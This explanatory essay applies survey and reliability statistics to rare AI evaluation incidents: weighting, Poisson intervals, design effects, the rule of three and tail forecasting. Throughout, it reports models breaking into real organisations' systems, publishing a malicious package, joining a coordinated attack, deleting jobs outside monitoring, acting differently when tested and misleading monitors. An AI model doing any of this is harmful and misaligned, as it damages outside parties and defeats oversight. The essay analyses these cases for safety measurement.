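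When runs have different chances of selection, the share of cases in the sample no longer equals the share in the collection. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general correction in 1952. If πᵢ is the chance that the sample includes run i, each case found counts as 1/πᵢ cases:

estimated total = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the cases found.

To estimate the total number of affected runs, the developer counts each affected run in the sample as 1/πᵢ, where πᵢ is that run's chance of being selected. Over many repeated samples, each affected run adds one to the estimate on average. The estimate is therefore correct on average, even if some runs are more likely to be selected than others, as long as the developer knows every run's chance and none is zero.

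Suppose the developer reads all 2,000 outside tests and another 2,000 of the remaining 139,006 runs, and finds six cases in the first group and none in the second. Each case in the first group has a weight of one, so the estimated total is six. Without the weights, the developer would apply the rate of six in 4,000 to the whole collection and wrongly estimate that it contained about 212 cases.

Finding one case in the sample of 2,000 from the second group would raise the estimated total from six to about 76, because that case would have a weight of 139,006/2,000, or 69.5. The new estimate would be very uncertain, since one case in 2,000 is compatible with anything from about two to about 390 cases in the second group.

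The same issue affects rates based on monitoring. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic puts certain unwanted actions at fewer than 0.01% of *monitored* completions, which may differ from the rate across all completions. Suppose a monitor examines 25% of one million risky completions and 0.2% of 99 million others, and finds 50 cases in the first group and two in the second. The raw rate is 52 in 448,000, or about 0.012%. Weighting the cases to account for the different sampling rates gives 50 × 4 + 2 × 500, or 1,200 cases in 100 million completions, a rate of 0.0012%. The raw rate is about ten times too high as an estimate for all completions, so a reader needs to know whether a published figure is weighted.

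### An average of 0.025%

Anthropic estimated that Mythos 5 excused bad behaviour as simulated in 0.025% of training episodes, but this figure is an average over very different tasks. Most of the cases came from a subset of tasks in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Flaws in these environments made the intended solution to some tasks unavailable, and the model tried other things, such as fabricating data and guessing large numbers of passwords.

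Suppose, for illustration, that this subset made up 1% of all episodes and contained all the cases. The rate within it would then be 2.5%. To estimate the overall rate of 0.025% to within a fifth of its value, the developer would need a random sample of about 384,000 episodes. Estimating the 2.5% rate to within a fifth of its value would take only about 3,750 episodes from the subset, and the developer could then multiply the result by 1% to get the overall rate.

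This shortcut works only if the other 99% of episodes contain almost no cases, which is hard to check. If their rate were 0.01%, the overall rate would be about 0.035%, which is 40% higher than if they contained none. A developer who read another 3,750 episodes drawn from that 99% would have about a 69% chance of finding no cases, so they would probably not notice the difference.

The average also provides little information about any particular task. An average of 0.025% could mean a very low rate everywhere or a serious problem in a few environments, so a developer deciding which environments to repair needs the rate within each.

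### When the cases are in the group that looked safe

Risk-weighted sampling works badly when the developer is wrong about which tests are dangerous. Suppose the developer reads the 2,000 transcripts from tests it considers dangerous and a random 278 (0.2%) of the other 139,006. If all six cases are in the second group, it has a 1.2% chance of finding any. Reading 2,278 transcripts chosen at random from the whole collection would have given it a 9% chance.

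It would have been easy to make this mistake with Anthropic's evaluations. The tasks were clearly risky, but a developer that sorted its runs by whether the sandbox was supposed to have internet access would have put all the July incidents in the safe group.

Sorting by recorded network connections would avoid relying on that belief. In its report of 30 July, Anthropic acknowledged that both it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In a follow-up letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed anything unusual before 23 July, including unexpected outgoing traffic. He wrote that the company had not answered when he first asked.

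A group with no chance of being sampled is a worse problem, because no weighting can correct for it. ai.rud.is describes an example from Anthropic's internal use of its models. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by the offline monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster. The agent started helpers that were also outside the monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

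thezvi recommends giving every output at least a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. Part of the reason is that Anthropic's monitoring leaves gaps that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. A minimum chance makes such gaps less predictable and allows the developer to calculate weights for everything. It doesn't make detection likely when there are few cases, however. At 0.02%, the chance of selecting any of six affected items is 0.12%.

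### How auditors choose a sample size

Financial auditors have a method for errors that should be almost absent, called discovery sampling. The auditor chooses an error rate that would be unacceptable and reads enough records to have a stated chance, often 95%, of finding at least one error if the true rate is that high. For a rate θ in a large collection, the required number is

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − θ), or about 3/θ.

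This comes to 299 records for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. By the same rule, the 1,000 random transcripts that Anthropic drew when assessing Claude Opus 4.6 were enough to catch a behaviour present in 0.3% of the mixture. For the rate in Anthropic's July search, about one affected run in 23,500, the rule gives roughly 70,000 transcripts. The exact number, given in the first table, is lower at 55,000 because the simple rule does not account for how much of the collection has already been read.

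If a sample contains an error, auditors generally stop relying on that sample and examine the affected area more widely. They also combine sampling with complete checks, for instance by examining every payment above a certain amount and sampling the rest. An AI developer could similarly read every run in which a model contacted an outside address and sample the others.

Choosing the unacceptable rate is harder for AI incidents than for accounting errors. An auditor can tolerate errors in a few small invoices because they may not change whether a company's accounts are broadly right. But one run in which a model breaks into a hospital's systems could matter more than thousands of ordinary runs. If a single affected run is unacceptable, k is 1 and the detection formula becomes P = f, so a 95% chance of finding that run requires reading 95% of the transcripts.

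## What rate does a handful of incidents imply?

Anthropic's July search found six affected runs among 141,006, or 4.3 per 100,000. The true rate is higher if the search missed any. The figure also excludes the January run, which came from a separate set of transcripts whose size Anthropic has not given. Even if the search found every case, six cases give only a rough estimate of how often such runs occur, and it is debatable whether six is the right count or 141,006 the right denominator.

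### Intervals for small counts

Statisticians usually describe counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution. It fits when there are many opportunities for an event, each has a small chance of producing one, and one event doesn't make another more or less likely. If the average number of events is μ, the chance of seeing exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ ÷ k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The average μ is the rate per run times the number of runs. If the true average were six affected runs, a repeat of the whole testing programme would produce exactly six only 16% of the time. It would produce three or fewer about 15% of the time, and ten or more about 8% of the time.

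An exact interval gives the range of averages that could plausibly have produced the count. For six affected runs, the limits are 2.2, where the chance of seeing six or more is 2.5%, and 13.1, where the chance of seeing six or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing both by 141,006 runs gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 9.3 affected runs per 100,000. Counting the three incidents instead gives 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.2.

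The usual formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable at these counts. For three incidents it gives a range from −0.4 to 6.4. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples, but Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova warn against it for small ones in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025). Anthropic had far more than a few hundred runs but only six cases, and for a rare event the number of cases matters more than the number of runs.

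The Poisson model has one flaw, which is that it sets no ceiling on the count. This makes no difference for six cases in 141,006, but it does when a noticeable share of the runs are affected, as in AISI's ten of 122. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of cases in a fixed number of tries, is then the better choice. It has two common intervals. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same reasoning as the exact Poisson interval. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be a little too wide. The Wilson interval is an approximation that comes closer to 95% on average. For x cases in n runs, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

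[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

AISI's rate is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4% and a Clopper–Pearson interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. For Anthropic's July figures, the Clopper–Pearson and Poisson intervals are the same to within rounding.

### Six runs, three incidents or one misconfiguration?

All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. Whether they are depends partly on what the reader wants to predict.

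If Anthropic repeated the same 141,006 runs, with the same models, tasks and open connections, the fictional target in the Opus 4.7 task would again share its name with a real company. Each run of that task might or might not find the company, so the runs would be roughly independent trials, and the interval of 1.6 to 9.3 would be reasonable.

Most readers care more about next year's tests, which will include new tasks. A new fictional target may or may not share its name with a real company. That coincidence occurred once in July and led to four of the six affected runs. The task is therefore a better unit than the run for a forecast about new tasks. Anthropic reports that each incident involved a different fictional scenario, so there were three affected tasks.

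All three incidents arose from the same misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Three is therefore too high a count for estimating how often a new partner's environments will lead to attacks, because the incidents involved only one partner.

Runs can also influence each other directly. Other AI instances had probably left accounts in the real company's system, and those accounts could have made it look more like a legitimate target to Opus 4.7, although Anthropic has not shown that they did.

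AISI's tests provide better evidence of such influence. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI attributes most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

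The attack on Hugging Face is an extreme case. Roughly 1,200 agents were reading each other's messages, and 700 of them joined the attack, so the result is closer to one observation of one group than to 1,200 separate observations. In another test, with different early messages, almost all of them might join, or almost none. Treating the agents as independent would give a rate of 58%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 61%, which understates the uncertainty about how often an agent joins an attack.

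### The design effect

Survey researchers have long had a similar problem, because people in the same village tend to give similar answers. Interviewing 20 people in each of 50 villages therefore yields less information than interviewing 1,000 people from all over the country. The statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all the observations were independent. For groups of equal size, it is

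design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In an AI evaluation, m is the number of runs of each task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. The correlation is zero if knowing the task doesn't help predict the result, and one if all runs of a task turn out the same. The effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by the design effect.

After its incidents, Anthropic tested models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, running each scenario five times, for a total of 60 runs per model. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the 60 runs would give as much information as 20 independent runs. Running each scenario 100 times would give 1,200 runs, equivalent to only about 24 independent ones. New scenarios would add much more information than further repeats. Anthropic makes the same point about an experiment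 in which it questioned Claude Mythos 5 after particular actions. More samples from the same actions would hardly have improved precision, because repeated answers about one action are highly correlated.

The loss can be large in ordinary benchmarks too. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), an Anthropic paper, recommends clustered standard errors whenever questions come in related groups. Miller found that on some popular tests these were more than three times as large as the usual standard errors. The design effect is a ratio of variances, which are squared standard errors, so on those tests it was more than nine.

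Kish's formula cannot be applied directly to the July search, because Anthropic has not published the number of runs per task. For rare events, however, a rough estimate needs only the affected runs. If groups of cases arrive at random, a group of four adds 4², or 16, to the variance of the count, while four separate cases would add only four. One therefore squares the number of affected runs in each group, adds the squares, and divides by the total number of affected runs:

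(4² + 1² + 1²) ÷ 6 = 3.

The six affected runs therefore count as about two independent runs. If all six belong to one group because they arose in one partner's environments, the design effect is 6²/6 = 6, and they count as only one.

The interval's endpoints are the exact Poisson limits for the effective number of cases, multiplied by the design effect and divided by 141,006. The estimate stays at 4.3 per 100,000.

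| Unit treated as independent | Affected units | Design effect | 95% interval, affected runs per 100,000 | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 6 | 1 | 1.6 to 9.3 | 6 |
| Task | 3 | 3 | 0.5 to 15 | 30 |
| Partner's environments | 1 | 6 | 0.1 to 24 | 220 |

The lower two rows are approximate, since nobody can estimate a design effect well from three tasks, let alone one partner. But the interval based on single runs is clearly too narrow for forecasting new tasks.

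Even a weak correlation can cause this. If Anthropic had run each task 400 times, a correlation of only 0.005 between runs of the same task would produce a design effect of three. An analyst who measured a correlation that close to zero might wrongly ignore it.

### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap finds the interval by simulation, without a formula for the design effect. A computer draws tasks at random from the original list, with replacement, until it has as many as before, including all of a task's runs each time it draws that task. Some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The computer then calculates the rate in this new collection and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval.

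If the 141,006 runs came from a large number of tasks of similar size, this would give an interval of zero to about 11 affected runs per 100,000. The lower limit is zero because about 5% of the simulated collections contain none of the three affected tasks, but the true rate can't be zero for something that has happened. The upper limit is probably too low as well, because the simulation can only reuse tasks already on the list and so can't include a new task in which, for example, 40 runs attack the same company.

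The cluster bootstrap therefore works poorly with only three affected tasks. It works much better for common behaviour that appears across many different tasks, such as the mild biased reasoning that Anthropic's classifier flagged in about 2% of training episodes. For the July incidents, the rough design effect is more useful, and the exact Poisson interval for three incidents is a simple check on it.

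### Which runs belong in the denominator?

The estimate stays at 4.3 per 100,000 if we change the unit, although the interval widens. It does change with the denominator, possibly by a factor of several hundred.

Dividing by all 141,006 runs gives the chance that a randomly chosen run is affected. This is the right figure for planning a search, because it determines how many transcripts someone has to read to find a case. It is a bad guide to how often a model will act this way once it is online and stuck, since the 141,006 probably include many runs in which the model never had a connection or solved the challenge without needing one.

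For that purpose, the denominator should be the number of runs in which the internet was reachable and the task could not be solved as set. Neither Anthropic's July account nor its September account gives this number. The table shows the rate for three possible denominators, with Clopper–Pearson intervals that treat the runs as independent.

| Runs that were online with an unsolvable task | Share of the 141,006 | Rate if six were affected | 95% interval |
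|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14% | 3.0% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| 2,000 | 1.4% | 0.30% | 0.11% to 0.65% |
| 20,000 | 14% | 0.030% | 0.011% to 0.065% |

All three rows are compatible with the published figures, because the overall rate is the share of runs in this situation multiplied by the rate among them. In the first row, 0.14% times 3.0% gives about 4.3 per 100,000, and the other two rows give the same result. The rows' intervals don't overlap, so at this stage a better count of the runs in this situation would help more than any refinement of the statistics.

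The cases in the numerator have to meet the same condition as the runs in the denominator, and some of the six may not. The research model's task clearly became unsolvable when its target shut down. Opus 4.7 had attacked its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without success, but that does not prove the task had no solution. It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 could have solved its task on a simulated package registry. Under a strict definition, as few as one of the six runs might count. A looser definition, such as any run where the model had stopped making progress, might include all six, but the denominator would then have to include every other run that got stuck while online.

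Parts of this count should be fairly easy for Anthropic and Irregular. The container in the Opus 4.7 task had a direct connection, so every run in a container configured the same way was online. The research model's target was set to shut down after 24 hours, so every run of that task still going after that had lost its target. Identifying stuck runs in general would be harder and would probably require a scanner.

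The length of the runs also matters. Each affected run had at least ten hours of active work, which gave the model far more opportunities than a run that ended after ten minutes. The Poisson model can account for this by measuring exposure in hours or actions instead of runs. But successive actions in one run are not independent either. In one follow-up experiment, Anthropic replayed the research model's run many times from the point where the model had originally recognised a real company and stopped. The model backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If each further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about 90% of the runs would have stopped after 400 actions. If the model's decisions were strongly correlated, most runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Multiplying a rate per action by the length of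 a run could therefore give a badly wrong result, even if the rate were accurate.

### Why AISI's 8.2% measures something else

AISI's rate of 8.2% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's 4.3 per 100,000. Much of the difference comes from the denominator, since all of AISI's runs were online. In some of them, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

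The numerators also differ. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. AISI counted runs with any unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations, including failed attempts, such as trying to persuade a maintainer to accept malicious code. Using Anthropic's definition would probably lower AISI's count, and using AISI's would probably raise Anthropic's, because a model that scanned a stranger's server and failed to get in would then count.

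Selection bias may also inflate the rate. The 122 runs come from the evaluation in which AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and an evaluation that attracts attention because of an incident will tend to have a higher rate than a typical one. AISI was still auditing its past evaluations when it published the figures. If other tests with open internet access turn out to contain no cases, including their runs would lower the rate.

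The overall rate also depends on which models AISI tested. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, and Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs but nine of the ten affected ones. Some of the affected runs were also connected, so the estimate is less certain than if they were independent. If the design effect were three, as in the task-level estimate for Anthropic, the Wilson interval would widen from 4.5%–14.4% to about 3%–21%.

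A third figure comes from Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag task, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs (Wilson interval 75% to 87%). Every run involved an impossible task, because the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, but the internet was simulated. An automated auditor, a program that plays the model's surroundings, was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects the rate to be higher than in a fixed environment. Anthropic doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in ordinary use, and the July figures similarly lack the number of runs in the dangerous situation.

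These rates can be used to estimate how many runs were online and stuck. If 8.2% of such runs led to an attack, Anthropic's six affected runs would imply about 73 of them. At 82%, they would imply about seven. Neither is a serious estimate, because the models, tasks and definitions of harm all differ. But both are below the smallest value in the table, so the six affected runs do not imply that thousands of models were in this position and behaved well.

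### Can events with a single cause have a rate?

The Next Web argues that the incidents were a supply-chain problem. If so, they had a common cause, and one could object that none of these rates means anything. The rate would drop to zero once somebody closed the connection, and an average over open and sealed environments would describe neither. Similarly, a hospital with one contaminated batch of saline would learn little from its infection rate among all patients.

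This criticism of the 4.3 per 100,000 figure is largely right. The figure depends on how many sealed or easily solved tests Anthropic ran alongside the open ones, and it would halve if the company doubled the number of harmless runs. Little is known about how often such misunderstandings occur, either. The July data contain one, which is compatible with an average of anything from 0.03 to 5.6, and nobody has published the number of partnerships in which it could have happened.

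However, the hospital would still want to know what share of the patients who received the contaminated saline fell ill. Here, that is the share of runs that led to an attack, out of those in which a model was online and stuck. This rate remains useful after the original fault is repaired, because the next open connection may have a different cause. AISI, for example, opened its connection deliberately, and its agents also acted against people and organisations outside the test. If another mistake left 5,000 runs online with unsolvable tasks, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 15 affected runs, and a rate of 3% about 150, provided the models and tasks were similar.

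## What does a search that finds nothing show?

If Anthropic's July search had found no affected runs among its 141,006, the true rate could still have been about two in 100,000. A search that finds nothing sets only an upper limit on the rate, and that limit applies to future runs only if they resemble the ones searched.

### The rule of three

If each run has a chance θ of containing the behaviour, and the runs are independent, the chance that none of n runs contains it is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

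(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is almost exactly −θ, so

θ ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* explained this "rule of three" to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 10% on the complication rate, and the exact equation gives 9.5%.

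For 141,006 runs, the limit is 2.1 per 100,000 if the search would have found every case. A search with recall r finds cases at a rate of rθ, so the limit becomes 3/(rn). With 50% recall, the limit is 4.3 per 100,000, or about 4,250 cases in 100 million similar runs. Anthropic's real search happened to find cases at this same rate. If cases occurred at that rate, a search of 141,006 runs with 50% recall would have about a 5% chance of finding none.

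The rule also requires the number of runs. METR didn't give one with its provisional finding about its own evaluations, and Anthropic didn't give one for its August check for models breaking out of its sandbox software, so an outsider can't calculate a limit from either. If cases come in clusters, as Anthropic's did, n should be the number of effectively independent runs, but a search that finds no cases can't show how strongly they cluster.

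*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding or multiplying upper limits makes the combined estimate even more pessimistic. For example, a developer might have ten sets of 10,000 runs, all without a case. The limit for each set is three cases in 10,000 runs, so adding the ten limits would allow 30 cases in the next 100,000 runs. Applying the rule once to all 100,000 runs would allow only three.

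### How the answer depends on the prior

The 95% in the rule of three means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a search of this size would find nothing at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, an analyst needs a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the search. The analyst then uses Bayesian statistics to combine the prior with the results.

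The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Before any runs, it therefore gives a 50% probability that a model attacks a stranger in more than half its runs, so it is not neutral. After n runs without a case, it gives a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/n, the same limit as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming very little, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, and its limit is about 1.9/n.

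A developer whose tests resemble Anthropic's could instead use an informative prior based on the July search. With the design effect of three estimated earlier, the six affected runs in 141,006 count as two cases in about 47,000 independent runs. A gamma distribution can represent this prior, and the developer updates it by adding its own cases to the two and its own runs to the 47,000. After 141,006 runs without a case, the mean of the updated distribution would be 2/188,000, or about 1.1 per 100,000.

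The table compares the three priors, assuming full recall and independent new runs.

| Prior | 95% upper limit after 1,000 clean runs, per 100,000 | 95% upper limit after 141,006 clean runs, per 100,000 | Chance of at least one case in the next 141,006 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 300 | 2.1 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 190 | 1.4 | 29% |
| Based on Anthropic's July search | 9.9 | 2.5 | 67% |

After 1,000 runs, the choice of prior affects the limit more than the runs do. The informative prior gives a limit 30 times lower than the uniform prior does, and almost all of that difference comes from Anthropic's data. After 141,006 runs, the limits are much closer, but the chance of a case in the next 141,006 runs still ranges from 29% to 67%, depending on the prior.

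*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends informative priors, partly because priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results. It also warns that using an upper limit as a cautious estimate can lead to poor decisions later. For example, suppose one outside partner's environments have produced no cases in 1,000 runs and another's have produced ten in 100,000. If a developer compared the first partner's upper limit (300 per 100,000) with the second's observed rate (10 per 100,000), it would direct most of its monitoring to the first, mainly because it had tested that partner's environments less.

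An informative prior can also be wrong. If the second developer's sandboxes were properly sealed, Anthropic's experience would make its estimate much too high.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low rates

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million runs with no case found, or six million if recall is 50%. Six million runs would cost about $11 million at the roughly $1.84 per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid. If each run took ten hours, as the shortest of Anthropic's affected runs did, six million runs would take almost 7,000 years one after another, or about eight months with 10,000 running at once. If the search found a single case, the developer would need about 9.5 million runs at the same recall.

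Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they began their earlier work because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this through testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that often no one can show that software meets such a requirement, even if it does.

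According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

Splitting the problem into parts can reduce the number of tests. An attack on an outside system requires both an open connection and a model that misuses it. If at most one run in 1,000 has an open connection, and at most one in 1,000 of those runs leads to an attack, the combined rate is at most one in a million. Each limit takes about 3,000 clean runs to establish at 95% confidence. However, the runs for the second part must resemble runs in which a connection is open by accident, including those where the task is impossible. AISI's ten affected runs out of 122 suggest the rate in such conditions can be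 far above one in 1,000.

### When future runs are different

These calculations all assume that the next run is like those already searched, which is no longer true when the model changes. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag task, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Thousands of clean runs by one model would therefore be only indirect evidence about its successor, even on the same task.

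Changing the tasks can matter just as much. Before the incidents, Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. More runs of the existing tests would not have filled that gap.

Longer runs give a model more opportunities to cause harm. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 and soon decided to upload a malicious package, but it took until around action 1,400 to publish one that real systems installed. It spent much of the intervening time trying to get an email account and a phone number. If the evaluation had stopped after 1,000 actions, no outside system would have run the package.

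Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August risk report describes an experiment in which the company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by any means. The commentary quotes the finding that this model cheated significantly less on one coding test when the setup was described as an evaluation of reward hacking. If a model recognises tests without being told, a search that finds nothing may mostly show how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested.

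Tests can also overstate the risk. When Anthropic put Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might have been more careful on the real internet. A developer who doesn't know whether a test overstates or understates the risk overall cannot simply add a safety margin to the rule of three.

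### Forecasting from near misses

Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a harmful output, but a count of zero doesn't show this difference. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one of every 200 answers to a particular question, a tester who asks it once will probably see nothing wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict the worst case among far more questions than they test.

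They first estimate each question's elicitation probability, p, which is the share of the model's answers to it that show the behaviour. They convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and select the ten highest-scoring questions. For each of these, they calculate the share of all test questions that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line to the ten points:

ln(share) = a × score + b.

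If the model will receive n questions in use, the most dangerous of them should be roughly a one-in-n question. Setting the share to 1/n gives its score as −(ln n + b)/a, which can be converted back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. For many distributions, the highest values approximately follow such a line.

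For example, in an invented test of 1,000 questions, one question in 100 might have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 might reach 1%. From the first point to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, −ln p falls by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold, to 3.1 and then 2.0. The developer would therefore expect the worst of 10,000 questions to have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%, even though no question in the test went much above 1%.

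Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. On four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 test questions to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% when they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000.

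The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, gave a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The method underestimated the worst question 34% of the time, and the bell curve underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here because they give a developer false confidence, but some are unavoidable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of n questions is above some level of risk as 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the share of all questions above that level. When s is 1/n, this is about 63%. Even someone who knew the exact level of risk that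 one in n questions exceeds would therefore underestimate the worst of n questions about 63% of the time. The method did so only 34% of the time, so its fitted line seems to err on the high side.

In the experiments most like a search that finds nothing, almost no test question exceeded a chosen threshold, and Jones and colleagues forecast how common questions above it would be in a larger set. Their average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six or seven, against 3.3 to 4.0 orders for the bell curve. They also used multiple-choice questions to forecast whether different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) would lead a model to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability any prompt would produce were off by an average of five percentage points, or 14 when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability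 above 50%. In these tests the model only chose between two answers, which is very different from carrying out a 30-hour attack.

### Later work on the same problem

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that the extrapolation works only if the highest scores keep following the line up to deployment scale, and for several common distributions they do not. The forecast can also be far too low if a type of task is common enough to turn up in deployment but too rare to appear in the test set.

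The Opus 4.7 incident involved a task of this kind, because its fictional target shared a name with a real company. If one task in 5,000 had this flaw, a test of 1,000 tasks would have an 82% chance of including no flawed tasks, while a set of 100,000 would include about 20. The ten highest scores in the test would probably come from unrelated tasks, and nothing would make the line bend upwards.

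Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the questions change, and they made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many questions as they tested. They calculated most of the probabilities directly from the model's computations, as the chance that it would produce a particular sentence or keyword. An attack on a server has no fixed wording, so a developer would have to repeat each task many times to estimate the probability of one. Repeating 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and even then the estimate for a task will often be zero if the true probability is well below 1%.

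Some methods measure small probabilities more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks* uses importance sampling, which deliberately produces harmful outputs more often and then weights them down to estimate their natural frequency. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RARETRAP, which breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one output in ten reaches a first level of severity, and one in ten of those reaches a second, the second level has a rate of one in 100. Six such steps can measure a rate of one in a million without a million runs.

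RARETRAP's average estimates fell within the 95% interval from ordinary random sampling in all four comparisons, two on excessively long outputs and two on endless repetition. This is encouraging, but ordinary sampling can only check rates high enough for it to find some cases. Output length is also easy to grade. To use the method on attacks, a developer would need a severity scale whose early steps lead to the later ones. Mythos 5's search for an email account might belong on such a scale, but Opus 4.7 did little unusual before it came across the real company.

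### No further case in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's wider scan found the four known incidents and no other case of similar or worse severity. Applying the rule of three to all 481 million transcripts would put the rate of further cases below one in 160 million, but the transcripts are far too varied for this figure to be much use as a forecast.

The scan can support stronger conclusions about past runs. It covered the whole set, so the uncertainty about what the set contains comes from missed cases, not from sampling. If k further cases exist and the scan catches each with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of missing them all is (1 − r)ᵏ. With 90% recall, finding no further cases makes it implausible at the 5% level that two or more exist. With 50% recall, up to four could plausibly remain, and with 20% recall, up to 13. The results for 90% and 50% recall are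 reassuring because they would rule out a large hidden group of similar attacks in the logs.

They apply only to the kinds of cases the scan could catch. The first stage would miss nearly all attacks that left no public address or web address in the transcript, so finding none would put no upper limit on how many there were. The result also doesn't cover transcripts outside the set or incidents Anthropic considered less severe.

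The second stage had a different weakness, since it depended on Claude's reading of the transcripts. In Anthropic's later tests, one monitor missed a known incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The wider scan did find this run, but similar reasoning in another transcript could have misled its reviewer. Such misses would not be independent, because the same pattern of reasoning could hide many cases.

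### The search of 133 million contractor exchanges

Anthropic's other large null result came from a search for misuse by people, not for unintended actions by models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic had to review the conversations themselves.

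Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful answers as a test). Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

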